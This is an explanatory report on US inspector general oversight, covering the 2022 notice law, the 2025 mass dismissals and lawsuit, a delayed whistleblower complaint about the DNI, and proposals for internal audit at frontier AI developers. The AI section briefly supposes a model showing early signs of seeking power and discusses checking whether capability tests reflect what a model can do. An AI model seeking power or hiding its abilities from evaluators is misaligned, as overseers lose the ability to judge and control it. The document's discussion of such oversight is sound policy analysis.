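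## The 2022 law on notice before removal and the dismissals of 2025

In April 2020 Trump gave the intelligence committees the required 30 days' notice, but they learned almost nothing from it. Congress responded by passing the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act's hardest test came in January 2025, when Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one day without telling Congress beforehand.

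### What Congress changed

The notice requirement predates 2022, although the Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress adopted it that year. For inspectors general under the 1978 Act, the Congressional Research Service traces it to a 2008 reform law, and the IC IG's own statute has included it since 2010. The 2022 Act dealt with what the notice must contain and with the ways presidents had got around it, making similar changes for both groups. Each part of the IC IG's version, in section 3033 of the U.S. Code, addresses something that happened to Atkinson.

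| Atkinson's case in 2020 | Section 3033 since the 2022 Act |
|---|---|
| Trump gave lost confidence as his only reason | The President must send the committees a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", at least 30 days before the removal |
| Members of Congress had questioned Atkinson's conduct, and the White House never said whether that played a part | If an open or completed inquiry relates to the removal, the President must name the body responsible and pass on any completed findings |
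| Trump put him on leave at once, for the whole notice period | The President may not put the IC IG on nonduty status (paid leave away from the office) in the 30 days before removal, unless the IC IG's presence poses a threat |
| Trump's acting replacement was a lawyer from the intelligence agencies | The IC IG's "first assistant" takes over, unless the President gives notice of another choice from an inspector general's office |

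Under the new wording on reasons, a president must point to something the inspector general did or failed to do, so the bare loss of confidence that satisfied the court in the *Walpin* case is no longer enough. The law still doesn't limit which acts or failures count. A president could write, truthfully and in detail, that he was dismissing the IC IG for sending Congress a complaint about him, and the letter would comply. The Act relies on presidents not wanting to write such a letter. Requiring a specific accusation also helps because a committee can check it, unlike a loss of confidence.

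The clause on inquiries protects inspectors general from vague hints of misconduct. CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, has an Integrity Committee that looks into allegations against them. Its members are four inspectors general, an FBI representative and the director of the Office of Government Ethics. If that committee had cleared an IC IG of the charge behind a dismissal, the President would have to send its findings to Congress. While an inquiry is open, however, the President only has to name the body conducting it, so a president could encourage an ally to open an inquiry and dismiss the inspector general before it found anything.

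Outside the 30 days before a removal, the Act lets the President put the IC IG on leave after giving the committees detailed reasons 15 days ahead. Only the President may do this, so a director cannot use leave to stop an audit. If the President determines that the IC IG's presence poses a threat, the leave can start on the day the committees are told, even during the 30 days. The list of threats in Section 3033 comes from a general law on leave for federal employees: danger to people, destruction of evidence, loss of or damage to government property, and harm to other legitimate government interests. The last is so broad that a president could claim it applies to almost any official with access to so many secrets. No court or committee has to agree first, but the President must make the accusation in writing, with details.

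A President gains much more from a dismissal if he can also choose who takes over the files, and the successor rules limit that choice. Anyone he picks over the first assistant must be a senior employee who has spent at least 90 of the previous 365 days in an inspector general's office. The legal posts that Monheim held before he replaced Atkinson would not have counted toward the 90 days. The President must also give the committees 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, and the first assistant runs the office in the meantime. However, the rules apply when the IC IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job, and they do not mention dismissal. The Congressional Research Service describes the matching rule in the 1978 Act as covering a vacancy that arises for any reason. Congress surely meant the same here, given what had prompted the law, but a president's lawyers could argue that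 dismissals are not covered.

The Act's weakest point is that it does not specify what happens if a president ignores it. Congress could have made a removal without notice void, or required a court to reinstate the inspector general for the rest of the 30 days. It did neither, so a dismissed inspector general has to persuade a judge to grant a remedy that is not in the Act.

President Joe Biden was the first to remove an inspector general under the new requirements. In 2024 he dismissed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays railway workers' pensions. Congress had never meant to make inspectors general irremovable, and this case suggests that a president who wants to remove one can do so while following the procedure.

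### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, his personnel office sent a large group of inspectors general the same two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities" as the reason for their removal. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* counts 17, and the Congressional Research Service counts 18. Their agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*.

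Congress had received no notice. The emails were identical, so the reason they gave was not case-specific. The rules on leave did not apply because the removals took effect at once. When reporters asked Trump about the dismissals, he said that he did not know the officials, but that some people had thought "some were unfair or some were not doing their job". Those could be good reasons to remove a particular official, but a president who doesn't know the officials can hardly explain what each of them did wrong.

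Trump also called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do", which would be a fair description of a new president replacing the officials who carry out his policies. "Changing priorities" is a sensible reason to replace someone who runs a program, but it makes less sense for an inspector general, who examines whatever programs the administration chooses and whom the law requires presidents to select without regard to political affiliation.

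The dismissals affected the oversight of intelligence work within cabinet departments. Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose authority extended to the NSA and the department's three other intelligence agencies. He also dismissed the State Department's inspector general, whose remit included that department's intelligence work. Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, which also has an intelligence arm, was one of only two inspectors general of cabinet departments who kept their jobs.

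All 18 inspectors general in the Congressional Research Service's count held posts under the 1978 Act, so the count excludes the IC IG and the CIA's inspector general, whose offices have their own statutes. Those statutes gave the two officials little reassurance, because the rules protecting them were nearly the same as the ones Trump had just ignored.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025. Besides Storch, the plaintiffs were the inspectors general of the Departments of State, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and of the Small Business Administration. They asked the federal district court in Washington to declare their removals ineffective, let them return to work and award them back pay. A group of senators filed a brief supporting them, and the state of Florida filed one supporting the government.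 Judge Ana Reyes denied them emergency relief two days after they sued.

Reyes doubted early on that winning would help the plaintiffs much. In March she asked them why the public interest favoured reinstating people who might serve for only 30 days, and might spend those days on leave. The 2022 Act was supposed to prevent such leave, but her doubt was reasonable because the President could have tried to use the Act's exception for threats. But she was also uncomfortable with letting a president break the law without consequence. While she considered the case, Trump nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies. One of those nominations moved forward in June, and the plaintiffs asked her to rule quickly.

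Judge Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025. According to FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, she wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the 1978 Act, and that the plaintiffs had raised "compelling arguments" for reinstatement. But a court will order relief like reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the plaintiffs' inability to do their jobs for 30 days was not such harm. She added, in a passage that Law & Crime reproduces, that if she reinstated them, the President could lawfully remove them after 30 days by sending Congress the required notice and reasons.

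Judge Reyes said the removals were unlawful, but her order gave the plaintiffs nothing. She did not formally decide the merits of their claims or whether the Constitution allows the notice rule. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, who had not joined the suit, told Government Executive (2025) that the court's recognition of a violation still mattered. Reyes is unlikely to reinstate the plaintiffs. The Congressional Research Service describes her ruling as one made at a preliminary stage, but the docket shows that she treated their request as one for a permanent injunction.

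Her reasoning may well follow from the earlier cases that bound her, but she counted only the month of work that the eight plaintiffs lost. Congress also lost its time to ask questions, but no member of Congress was a party to the suit. Under her reasoning, courts could almost never enforce a notice rule by reinstatement. The President may remove an inspector general for any reason once the 30 days are up, so the harm to that person from skipping the notice will always look small.

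Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about a different agency. After that decision, she told both sides on July 20, 2026 to prepare requests for summary judgment, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The docket showed no appeal as of July 22. The plaintiffs can still seek remedies such as back pay. They argue that their removals never took legal effect, so if they win, the government could owe them more than a month's salary each. Even that would be unlikely to deter a president who wanted to remove them.

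### How far Congress may go in protecting an inspector general

Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter despite this limit. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the limit violated the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single President, so any officer who uses some of that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove that officer at will.

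The best argument for treating inspectors general differently is that they have little power. The Court held that the commission used executive power when it made binding regulations, decided cases and sued in the name of the United States. An inspector general does none of these things and cannot make an agency accept a recommendation. But inspectors general can compel private companies to produce documents, and some have staff who may make arrests, which looks very much like executing the law. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power, so a judge could easily conclude that investigating the executive branch from inside it is part of running it.

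Another argument depends on rank. The Court did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior who reports to the President. The IC IG seems to be one, since the DNI supervises the office. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had recognised an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, based mainly on *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). An inspector general comes fairly close to that description. In two older cases the Court had also upheld limits on removing certain inferior officers, but department heads had appointed those officers, whereas the President appoints the IC IG. By that reasoning, the inspectors general of the DIA and the NGA, whom their own directors appoint, might have a better constitutional claim to protection than the IC IG. That would be odd, because they depend most on the people they inspect. This argument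 may not hold anyway, since the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* has put the older decisions in doubt too.

On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. Inspectors general would struggle to claim a comparable tradition, since Congress created most of their offices in 1978 or later.

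A notice rule restricts a president much less than a for-cause rule, because he can still dismiss an inspector general for any reason. The government nevertheless argued in *Storch* that the 1978 Act is an "unconstitutional intrusion" on the President's powers, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. A president who has to wait 30 days is not quite removing an officer at will. The reply is that a month's delay and an explanation do not make anyone independent of the President. In *Myers* (1926), the Court struck down a law under which the President needed the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. A notice rule gives Congress no such veto and only requires the President to inform it of his decision. The duty to give reasons is probably the safest part of the 2022 Act, followed by the duty to wait. The limits on leave look most vulnerable, since they can keep an official in the building,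 with access to files, against the President's wishes.

Supporters of for-cause protection for inspectors general argue that it would prevent arbitrary and political dismissals. Opponents say that presidents and agency heads need to be able to remove a poor performer, and that an inspector general who is hard to dismiss is accountable to nobody. Congress has given this stronger protection to the Postal Service's inspector general, who serves a seven-year term. Removal requires cause and the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the commission that regulates the service. That arrangement would be hard to copy at an intelligence agency, which has a single director and no board.

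The legal outlook was another good reason for Congress to prefer notice in 2022. The Supreme Court had grown steadily more sceptical of limits on removal since 2010, and a for-cause rule for inspectors general would have risked being struck down. *Slaughter* has made that risk much greater. Still, officials with for-cause protection did better in the lower courts than the inspectors general. Judges ordered the reinstatement of Slaughter and of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, before the Supreme Court intervened. The law those judges applied barred the President from dismissing the officials without cause, whereas the law Reyes applied allowed him to dismiss the inspectors general with a month's notice.

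Congress keeps some influence that does not depend on the courts, because the Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement until the President explains why the post is empty. The Senate did not hold out for long in 2025. By the end of June, nominees for at least two of the plaintiffs' posts had moved forward, although the court had not yet ruled on whether the posts were vacant.

### Smaller offices and fewer reports

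Inspector general offices across the government have lost nearly 1,500 staff since 2024, according to federal personnel data cited in FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit group that studies the civil service, found in July 2026 that some offices had published far fewer reports than usual in the six months from October 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites this analysis and connects it with the budget and staff cuts across the executive branch. The dismissals may also have contributed, as may the gaps in government funding during those months, which limited the work of the Homeland Security inspector general and others. The number of reports is also a crude measure of oversight, since one review like Helgerson's matters more than many audits of travel expenses.

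Many posts stayed vacant through 2025 and 2026, partly because nominations and Senate confirmations were slow. Acting inspectors general filled the gaps. CIGIE had warned Senate leaders in 2016 that people would inevitably see a permanent inspector general as more independent than an acting one, however able. An acting official who hopes for the permanent job also has a reason not to annoy the people who will decide on it. Some inspectors general and their staff disagreed when Congress's audit agency surveyed them for a 2018 report, pointing out that acting inspectors general have the same legal powers and are usually career employees who care about independence.

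That defence is weaker if the staff are not career employees. Government Executive reported in June 2026 that some inspectors general's offices now had political appointees in management positions, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked break with past practice. This also creates a problem for the 2022 Act's successor rules, which require the President to choose an acting inspector general from people who already work in such offices, presumably because Congress expected them to be career staff. A political appointee with the right grade and professional background would qualify after 90 days in one of these offices.

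The administration also put pressure on the inspectors general as a group. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld CIGIE's money, which shut the council down for more than a month. The shared website where inspectors general publish their reports went offline, as did several offices' own sites, including pages where the public could report fraud. The budget office released funds in November. By July 2026 a Republican bill in the House proposed abolishing the council, which recommends candidates for inspector general posts and investigates complaints against inspectors general.

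The Homeland Security office shows that an inspector general can keep the post and still lose much of the ability to do the job. The President's budget for 2027 proposes to cut 85 jobs and nearly $22 million from the office, while the department's own budget grows. The White House concedes in its budget documents that the job cuts will affect the office's capacity to oversee the department. In 2026 Cuffari wrote to Congress that the department's leaders had obstructed his work and blocked access to information he needed. He enclosed a message from the department's general counsel, James Percival, who regarded any notice to Congress that the department was denying him records "as in bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". An inspector general who cannot get records is supposed to tell Congress. If the department's lawyers treat doing so as misconduct, a president who wanted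 to dismiss Cuffari would already have a detailed, case-specific reason to put in the letter notifying Congress of the removal.

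## The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard and the inspector general's testimony of 2026

Trump's dismissals in January 2025 did not affect the IC IG's office. Tamara Johnson, a career official, was acting inspector general on May 21, 2025, when an intelligence employee submitted a complaint that included an allegation of wrongdoing by Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence. The employee wanted Congress to see the complaint, which the law allows even when the inspector general has not found it credible, but Congress did not see it for more than eight months.

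### What the employee alleged

Most of what the public knows comes from a letter that Christopher Fox, Johnson's successor, sent to the leaders of the intelligence committees on February 2, 2026. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) describes two allegations of politically motivated conduct. The first was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report, and the second was that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Fox did not reveal the subject of the report or the nature of the crime, and his letter does not make clear what role Gabbard allegedly played.

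In early June 2025, Johnson determined that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Her office closed the matter that month and took no further investigative steps.

The employee still chose to go to the committees. Because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, the employee first needed the director's instructions on secure delivery, and the law sets no deadline for providing them. From June onward, the inspector general's office asked ODNI for the instructions at least once a month, according to Bertrand (2026) in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence and reporting of a potential crime*.

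### Eight months of waiting for instructions

Fox's letter gives this sequence for the months that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | Johnson issues her second determination |
| October 1 | A 43-day government shutdown begins |
| Late October | Fox, newly confirmed as IC IG, gains access to the complaint |
| December 1 | ODNI's general counsel, Jack Dever, is able to read it |
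| December 4 | Fox and Dever raise it with Gabbard, who promises instructions as soon as possible. Dever says later that day that the White House Counsel must first review it |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard approves the delivery |
| February 2 | Fox carries the complaint to Congress by hand |

Fox blamed much of the delay on classification. He called the intelligence behind the complaint the most sensitive his office had received in an urgent concern case. Officials would normally share such material only orally, and only with the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders of both parties and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. Anyone who handled the complaint therefore needed access to the intelligence. The newsletter SpyTalk reported that the complaint was locked in a safe when Fox took office, and he did not get access until late October. Dever, whose office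 had to work out the instructions, got access about a month after that.

The director's own lawyer thus had to wait nearly six months to read a disclosure that the law permits. The access clause in section 3033 did not help, because it covers the IC IG and not the director's lawyers.

Fox also cited the shutdown and changes of leadership at ODNI, including the confirmation of a new general counsel. The shutdown began almost four months after Johnson's second determination, so it cannot explain the delay over the summer. It was over by December 4, and after that date everyone who needed to read the complaint apparently could. Gabbard had also promised to act, yet the instructions took another eight weeks. Only a White House review for executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold some internal communications from Congress, remained. The steps in section 3033 include no such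 review. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, took it as a sign that the complaint somehow involved the White House. He may be right, though government lawyers sometimes check for privilege as a precaution.

Gabbard said in December that nobody had told her the request was pending. Either her staff received a request every month for half a year about a complaint against her and did not tell her, or she knew and let it wait. The public cannot tell which. The law treats both cases the same because it lets the director decide the timing even when the complaint is about the director.

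The Ukraine complaint of 2019 reached the House committee 44 days after the employee submitted it, while this one took 257 days. Atkinson had found the Ukraine complaint credible, so a legal deadline applied, and he wrote to the committee when the director missed it. Bakaj's main criticism was that nobody did anything similar in 2025. He told CBS that somebody only had to call Congress to warn that a complaint was coming and would be complicated to deliver.

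Section 3033 gave Johnson a way to do this, since the IC IG must tell the committees at once about any unresolved disagreement with the director that affects the office's work. She may not have regarded an unanswered request as a disagreement, but after several months it had much the same effect. Caution would have been understandable, because she was an acting official with a successor already nominated, and Trump had just dismissed most of the inspectors general at cabinet departments.

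Few people in Congress saw the complaint when Fox delivered it. Several members of the Gang of Eight and their staff read it and handed it back, along with copies of Johnson's two determinations. The law lets an employee contact the intelligence committees, but only four of the eight leaders are in the group because they lead one of those committees. Bakaj said the next day that he still had no instructions for sharing the complaint with the other members. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence on the day of the delivery. Gabbard had approved the delivery three days earlier, so the story itself can't have prompted her approval, although reporters may already have been asking questions.

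### Was it an urgent concern?

Fox told the committees that if the same matter came to him now, he would "likely determine" that it was not an urgent concern. One of his reasons was that Johnson's office had closed the file in June without investigating further. This is a weak reason, because the legal definition depends on how serious the alleged problem is, and closing the file does not make the problem less serious. Fox may have had better reasons in the classified material.

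Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, read the complaint and said he agreed with Johnson that it was not credible. He called the press coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. But Johnson had found only one of the two allegations not credible. She could not assess the other, a claim that a legal office had failed to report a possible crime, and the published timeline shows no attempt to assess it after June.

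Democrats focused on the delay. A spokeswoman for Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate committee, said the timeline showed that Gabbard did not understand "the basic obligations of her role". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said after reading the complaint that both its contents and the delay concerned him. Crawford's claim that the complaint was weak did not conflict with Warner's claim that it should have arrived the previous summer.

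Fox's position made his opinion harder to rely on. He had worked as an aide to Gabbard before Trump nominated him. In his *Statement for the Record* (2025) for his confirmation hearing on June 25, he thanked Trump and Gabbard for their trust in him. Johnson had made the second determination on the complaint about Gabbard 16 days earlier. The Senate confirmed Fox by 51 votes to 47, on party lines. CBS dates the vote to late October, but ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Welcomes Chris Fox as Intelligence Community Inspector General* (2025) is dated October 8. In his favour, Fox raised the complaint with Gabbard in person within about six weeks of reading it, and he gave the congressional leaders Johnson's determinations as well as his own view.

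Whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern matters more than the argument in February suggested, because it affects whether the employee may take the complaint to Congress. According to a flowchart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), an employee may still go to the committees if the complaint meets the definition but does not appear credible. If it does not meet the definition, the process ends, and the office considers whether to look into the matter by other means. Johnson decided that the Gabbard complaint met the definition but did not appear credible. Had Fox been in office in May 2025 and reached the view he expressed later, the employee would apparently have had no right under this procedure to send it to Congress.

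Such complaints used to reach the committees anyway, as Atkinson pointed out in 2019. In 2022, Congress left the question to the IC IG alone, which works well only if the inspector general is independent of the director.

The office received seven urgent concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none reached Congress as an urgent concern. Fox decided that three did not meet the definition. Two came from people who were not entitled to use the procedure, one employee withdrew, and one case was still open. Some of these decisions look routine, such as the one on a complaint about the handling of an individual employment dispute. In another case, about an alleged abuse of authority, the office's reasons included the employee's lack of "direct, firsthand knowledge" of what officials had intended. Section 3033 does not require such knowledge, and few employees would ever have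 it.

### The slow cases in Fox's testimony

On June 24, 2026, Fox testified to the House Intelligence Committee in a closed hearing. In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2026), which the committee published, he argued that the lack of independent oversight of intelligence had become one of the country's most significant security risks. He gave three examples of slow investigations.

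| Case | Delay |
|---|---|
| In February 2023 the office learned that an employee had bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company | The Justice Department took 19 months to decline to prosecute. The employee kept the job and the clearance throughout |
| In June 2021 a contractor searched the security files of 159 people without authorisation | The office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, whose removal took another 15 months |
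| In March 2021 the office began investigating a former senior official for contacting serving employees to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars | The first interview took place in December 2024, more than three years later |

Fox blamed these delays on his office's lack of law enforcement authority. Its investigators cannot make arrests or carry out search warrants, so they depend on the FBI and the Justice Department when they find a possible crime. He said FBI agents often do not know the compartments and customs of the intelligence agencies, while his own staff know them but lack the training to build a case that prosecutors can use. He noted that 25 other inspectors general already have the authority he wants.

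The argument has some force, especially for the second case. A contractor who may have been collecting the foreign contacts of 159 cleared people is an obvious risk, and 16 months is far too long to wait for an interview. But new powers would not have removed all the delay. Prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges, and their decision took 19 months in the firearms case. Revoking a clearance or removing a contractor is an administrative step that does not require the power of arrest.

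The third case fits his argument least well. Fox wrote that his investigators could not compel the former official to testify. That spring, his office had requested the power to carry out warrants, make arrests, carry firearms and use law enforcement databases, none of which obliges a suspect to answer questions. A subpoena for testimony would, but section 3033 currently gives the IC IG subpoenas for documents and other information.

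Fox also wrote that an IC IG with law enforcement authority could have been the "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier scandals, from the CIA's MKULTRA experiments on people to the interrogations after 2001. The record of those interrogations suggests otherwise. Helgerson found the abuses without such authority, and agents who had it would have had to take their evidence to the same Justice Department that had approved waterboarding. The authority would probably not have helped the NSA's inspector general in 2001 either, who did not know there was a program to investigate.

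### What Fox said about the agencies

Fox blamed "agentic tribalism", his term for officers putting loyalty to their own agency above loyalty to the mission. He described officers who treat oversight as an intrusion, invoke lengthy procedures when delay suits them and pretend to be confused by requests. He wrote that these tactics could stretch an investigation of a few weeks into months or years.

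His main example began in October 2025, when a private citizen alleged to ODNI that someone who worked for another intelligence agency, which Fox did not name, had committed crimes. ODNI told the agency by telephone and sent its leaders a draft memorandum as a courtesy. The draft spread to at least three other government bodies, and its contents reached the press. The agency's security office opened an investigation that covered only the ODNI staff who had first handled the allegations. Its officials later admitted to Fox's team that they had known they lacked the authority to investigate ODNI staff on their own.

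In January 2026 someone filed an urgent concern complaint about the agency's conduct. Fox asked several parts of the agency for their records, including its inspector general's office. That office had already begun a review of the same matter without telling him. When one of his investigators asked about it eight days into that review, the office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents". The law required a decision on the fourteenth day, and Fox was not confident that he had the evidence to make one.

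This is the most useful case in the testimony because the obstruction Fox describes came partly from another inspector general. The law relies on inspectors general to settle overlaps among themselves, but here one office did not tell the other that an overlap existed.

The testimony also gives only Fox's account. The hearing was closed, and no agency appears to have answered him in public. He works inside ODNI, whose staff were the ones wronged in his account, and was previously an aide to its director. Relations between Gabbard's office and the CIA were very poor when the dispute arose, according to a Reuters report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), though nothing public shows that the CIA was the agency in question. Fox did not mention the Gabbard complaint, which was delayed for eight months, mostly by ODNI and the White House. He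 did write that a review at the start of his tenure had found "systemic delays" in how his own office handled urgent concerns.

### Direct access without a connection

The office's semiannual report for the six months to March 2026, published a month before the hearing, supports Fox on one important point. The unclassified version contains no assurance that the office had full and direct access to the information it needed. It describes "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies and their inspectors general, and leaves the details to the classified version. The certification rule was meant to produce this kind of warning.

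The report also attributes the delays partly to the office's lack of a technical connection to most records outside ODNI. Its staff must ask an agency to find and send those records, and the people who do the searching sometimes work closely with the subject of the inquiry, or even for them. Someone who wants to hide a file can then search badly or warn a colleague without refusing the request.

Fox's office wants secure systems that would let its investigators search the agencies' files themselves. This would probably do more to uncover hidden programs than the power of arrest would, since investigators could search without revealing what they were looking for. It would also create a security risk, because any foreign intelligence service would want access to an account that can read the files of all 18 intelligence organisations. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the number of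 accounts and having someone outside the office check the record of searches.

The office also learns of only some complaints. Of the 318 it received in those six months, 111 came from ODNI and 101 from the general public. Only 14 came from the CIA and 17 from the NSA, though both are far larger than ODNI. Employees of those agencies presumably go to their own inspectors general. The notification system that Congress ordered in 2019 was supposed to fill this gap, but by 2026 it consisted of reports that staff compiled by hand from the few offices taking part.

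### Bills for 2027

In late 2026, Congress had before it two intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027 that addressed different parts of this record. Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deals with the problem in the Gabbard case. It would let an employee go to the committees without the director's instructions if the director gives none within seven calendar days of the employee's statement. The same would apply at the CIA. Under this rule, the employee in the Gabbard case could probably have reached Congress in June 2025.

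Under the rule, an employee with exceptionally sensitive information would have to arrange a secure delivery without official help if the director did not answer on time. That risk should give an honest director a strong reason to meet the deadline. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days. That might be the better rule, since it would take the job away from a director who may be the subject of the complaint, but the bill's text does not include it.

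Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who voted against the bill, welcomed section 306 but pointed out that employees must still give the director the details of their complaint before they can go to Congress, and that some fear retaliation. The committee rejected his whistleblower amendment nine to eight, on party lines. He wrote that the bill omitted protections the committee had approved in earlier years, in some cases five years in a row.

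The House bill, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved on July 20, would give Fox the law enforcement authority he asked for. Crawford had promoted the change with Senator Charles Grassley, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Grassley's separate bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4712* (2026), went to committee in June. The House bill would also require the agencies to give Congress the full cost of every program in the national intelligence budget. That could help the committees notice a program nobody has told them about, provided the agencies' accounts are reliable. ODNI's accounts are not yet reliable, since its auditors could not find enough evidence to give an opinion on its 2025 financial statements.

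A stronger IC IG might also frighten the people the office depends on. It is the central office to which intelligence agencies report suspected leaks, and Fox wants to make that system stricter. An employee who is unsure whether a complaint breaks a secrecy rule may hesitate to bring it to an office whose agents can make arrests. Inspectors general elsewhere both take complaints and enforce the law, but most of their complainants do not risk prosecution for describing the problem to the wrong person. The Senate bill states that the DNI has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. The IC IG works under the DNI's general supervision, so Congress would need to make clear that the DNI could not direct the new agents.

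Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. The previous year's intelligence authorisation, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation. That route looked difficult in 2026. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* (2026). On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

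Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If the bills fail, section 306 seems more likely to return than the other change, since even a senator who opposed the Senate bill supports it. The section would apply first to Jay Clayton, who became DNI after Gabbard resigned in June. Himes will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January and plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings at the intelligence agencies, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026). He said in February that he would keep pursuing the delayed complaint. As chairman he will be able to issue subpoenas about it, as Schiff did in 2019.

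## Proposals for an inspector general or its equivalent at AI developers

The proposals for AI companies copy different parts of the inspector general system Congress created for the intelligence agencies. Most would give an overseer access to the company's work and someone inside the company to report findings to. Very few address what happens when the chief executive wants to remove the overseer.

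### Auditors who report to the board

The most developed proposal is to adopt internal audit, an ordinary corporate practice. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need a team that checks how well they manage their risks. Such a team sits outside the chief executive's chain of command and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Most listed companies and banks already work this way.

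In the usual division of labour, the teams that build and sell a product are responsible for the risks it creates. Legal, security and safety staff help them and challenge their decisions, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

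Schuett's most useful example concerns the companies' safety frameworks, which at the time committed them to pause work on a model if their safeguards were inadequate for what it could do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company was following its framework seriously or only as a formality. They could also ask which dangerous abilities the company had not tested for, and whether the people who interpreted the test results had also built the model.

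Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors. Suppose an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. The auditors don't work for the head of research, so they could take the case to the board without the information leaving the company. Schuett admits that this is not a typical task for internal auditors, but it is a large part of an inspector general's job.

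The main difference between internal auditors and inspectors general is that auditors have no equivalent of Congress to report to. When Atkinson disagreed with the director, he could write to the House Intelligence Committee. If a board ignores its auditors, or the chief executive controls the board, the matter ends there. In November 2023, OpenAI's board voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, but he was back within days and the board was out (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. Better evidence might have helped the directors justify their decision, but they already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and that did not keep him out.

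Schuett also expects internal audit to slow companies down, and warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI well. When he revised the article in 2024, he found no public sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit team. He doesn't think internal audit should be voluntary, and expects governments will eventually have to regulate, as they already do with banks.

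### What the auditors would see

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address the practical questions that Schuett left open. They wrote with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Under the code, which many frontier developers have signed, each company should choose who is responsible for checking that it manages its most serious risks properly, and should report the results to its board.

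The paper divides the work into audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance. Model audits check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. System audits check who can access the weights and unreleased models, whether the logs record what those people do, and whether anyone responds to alarms. Governance audits check who may approve a release or override an objection.

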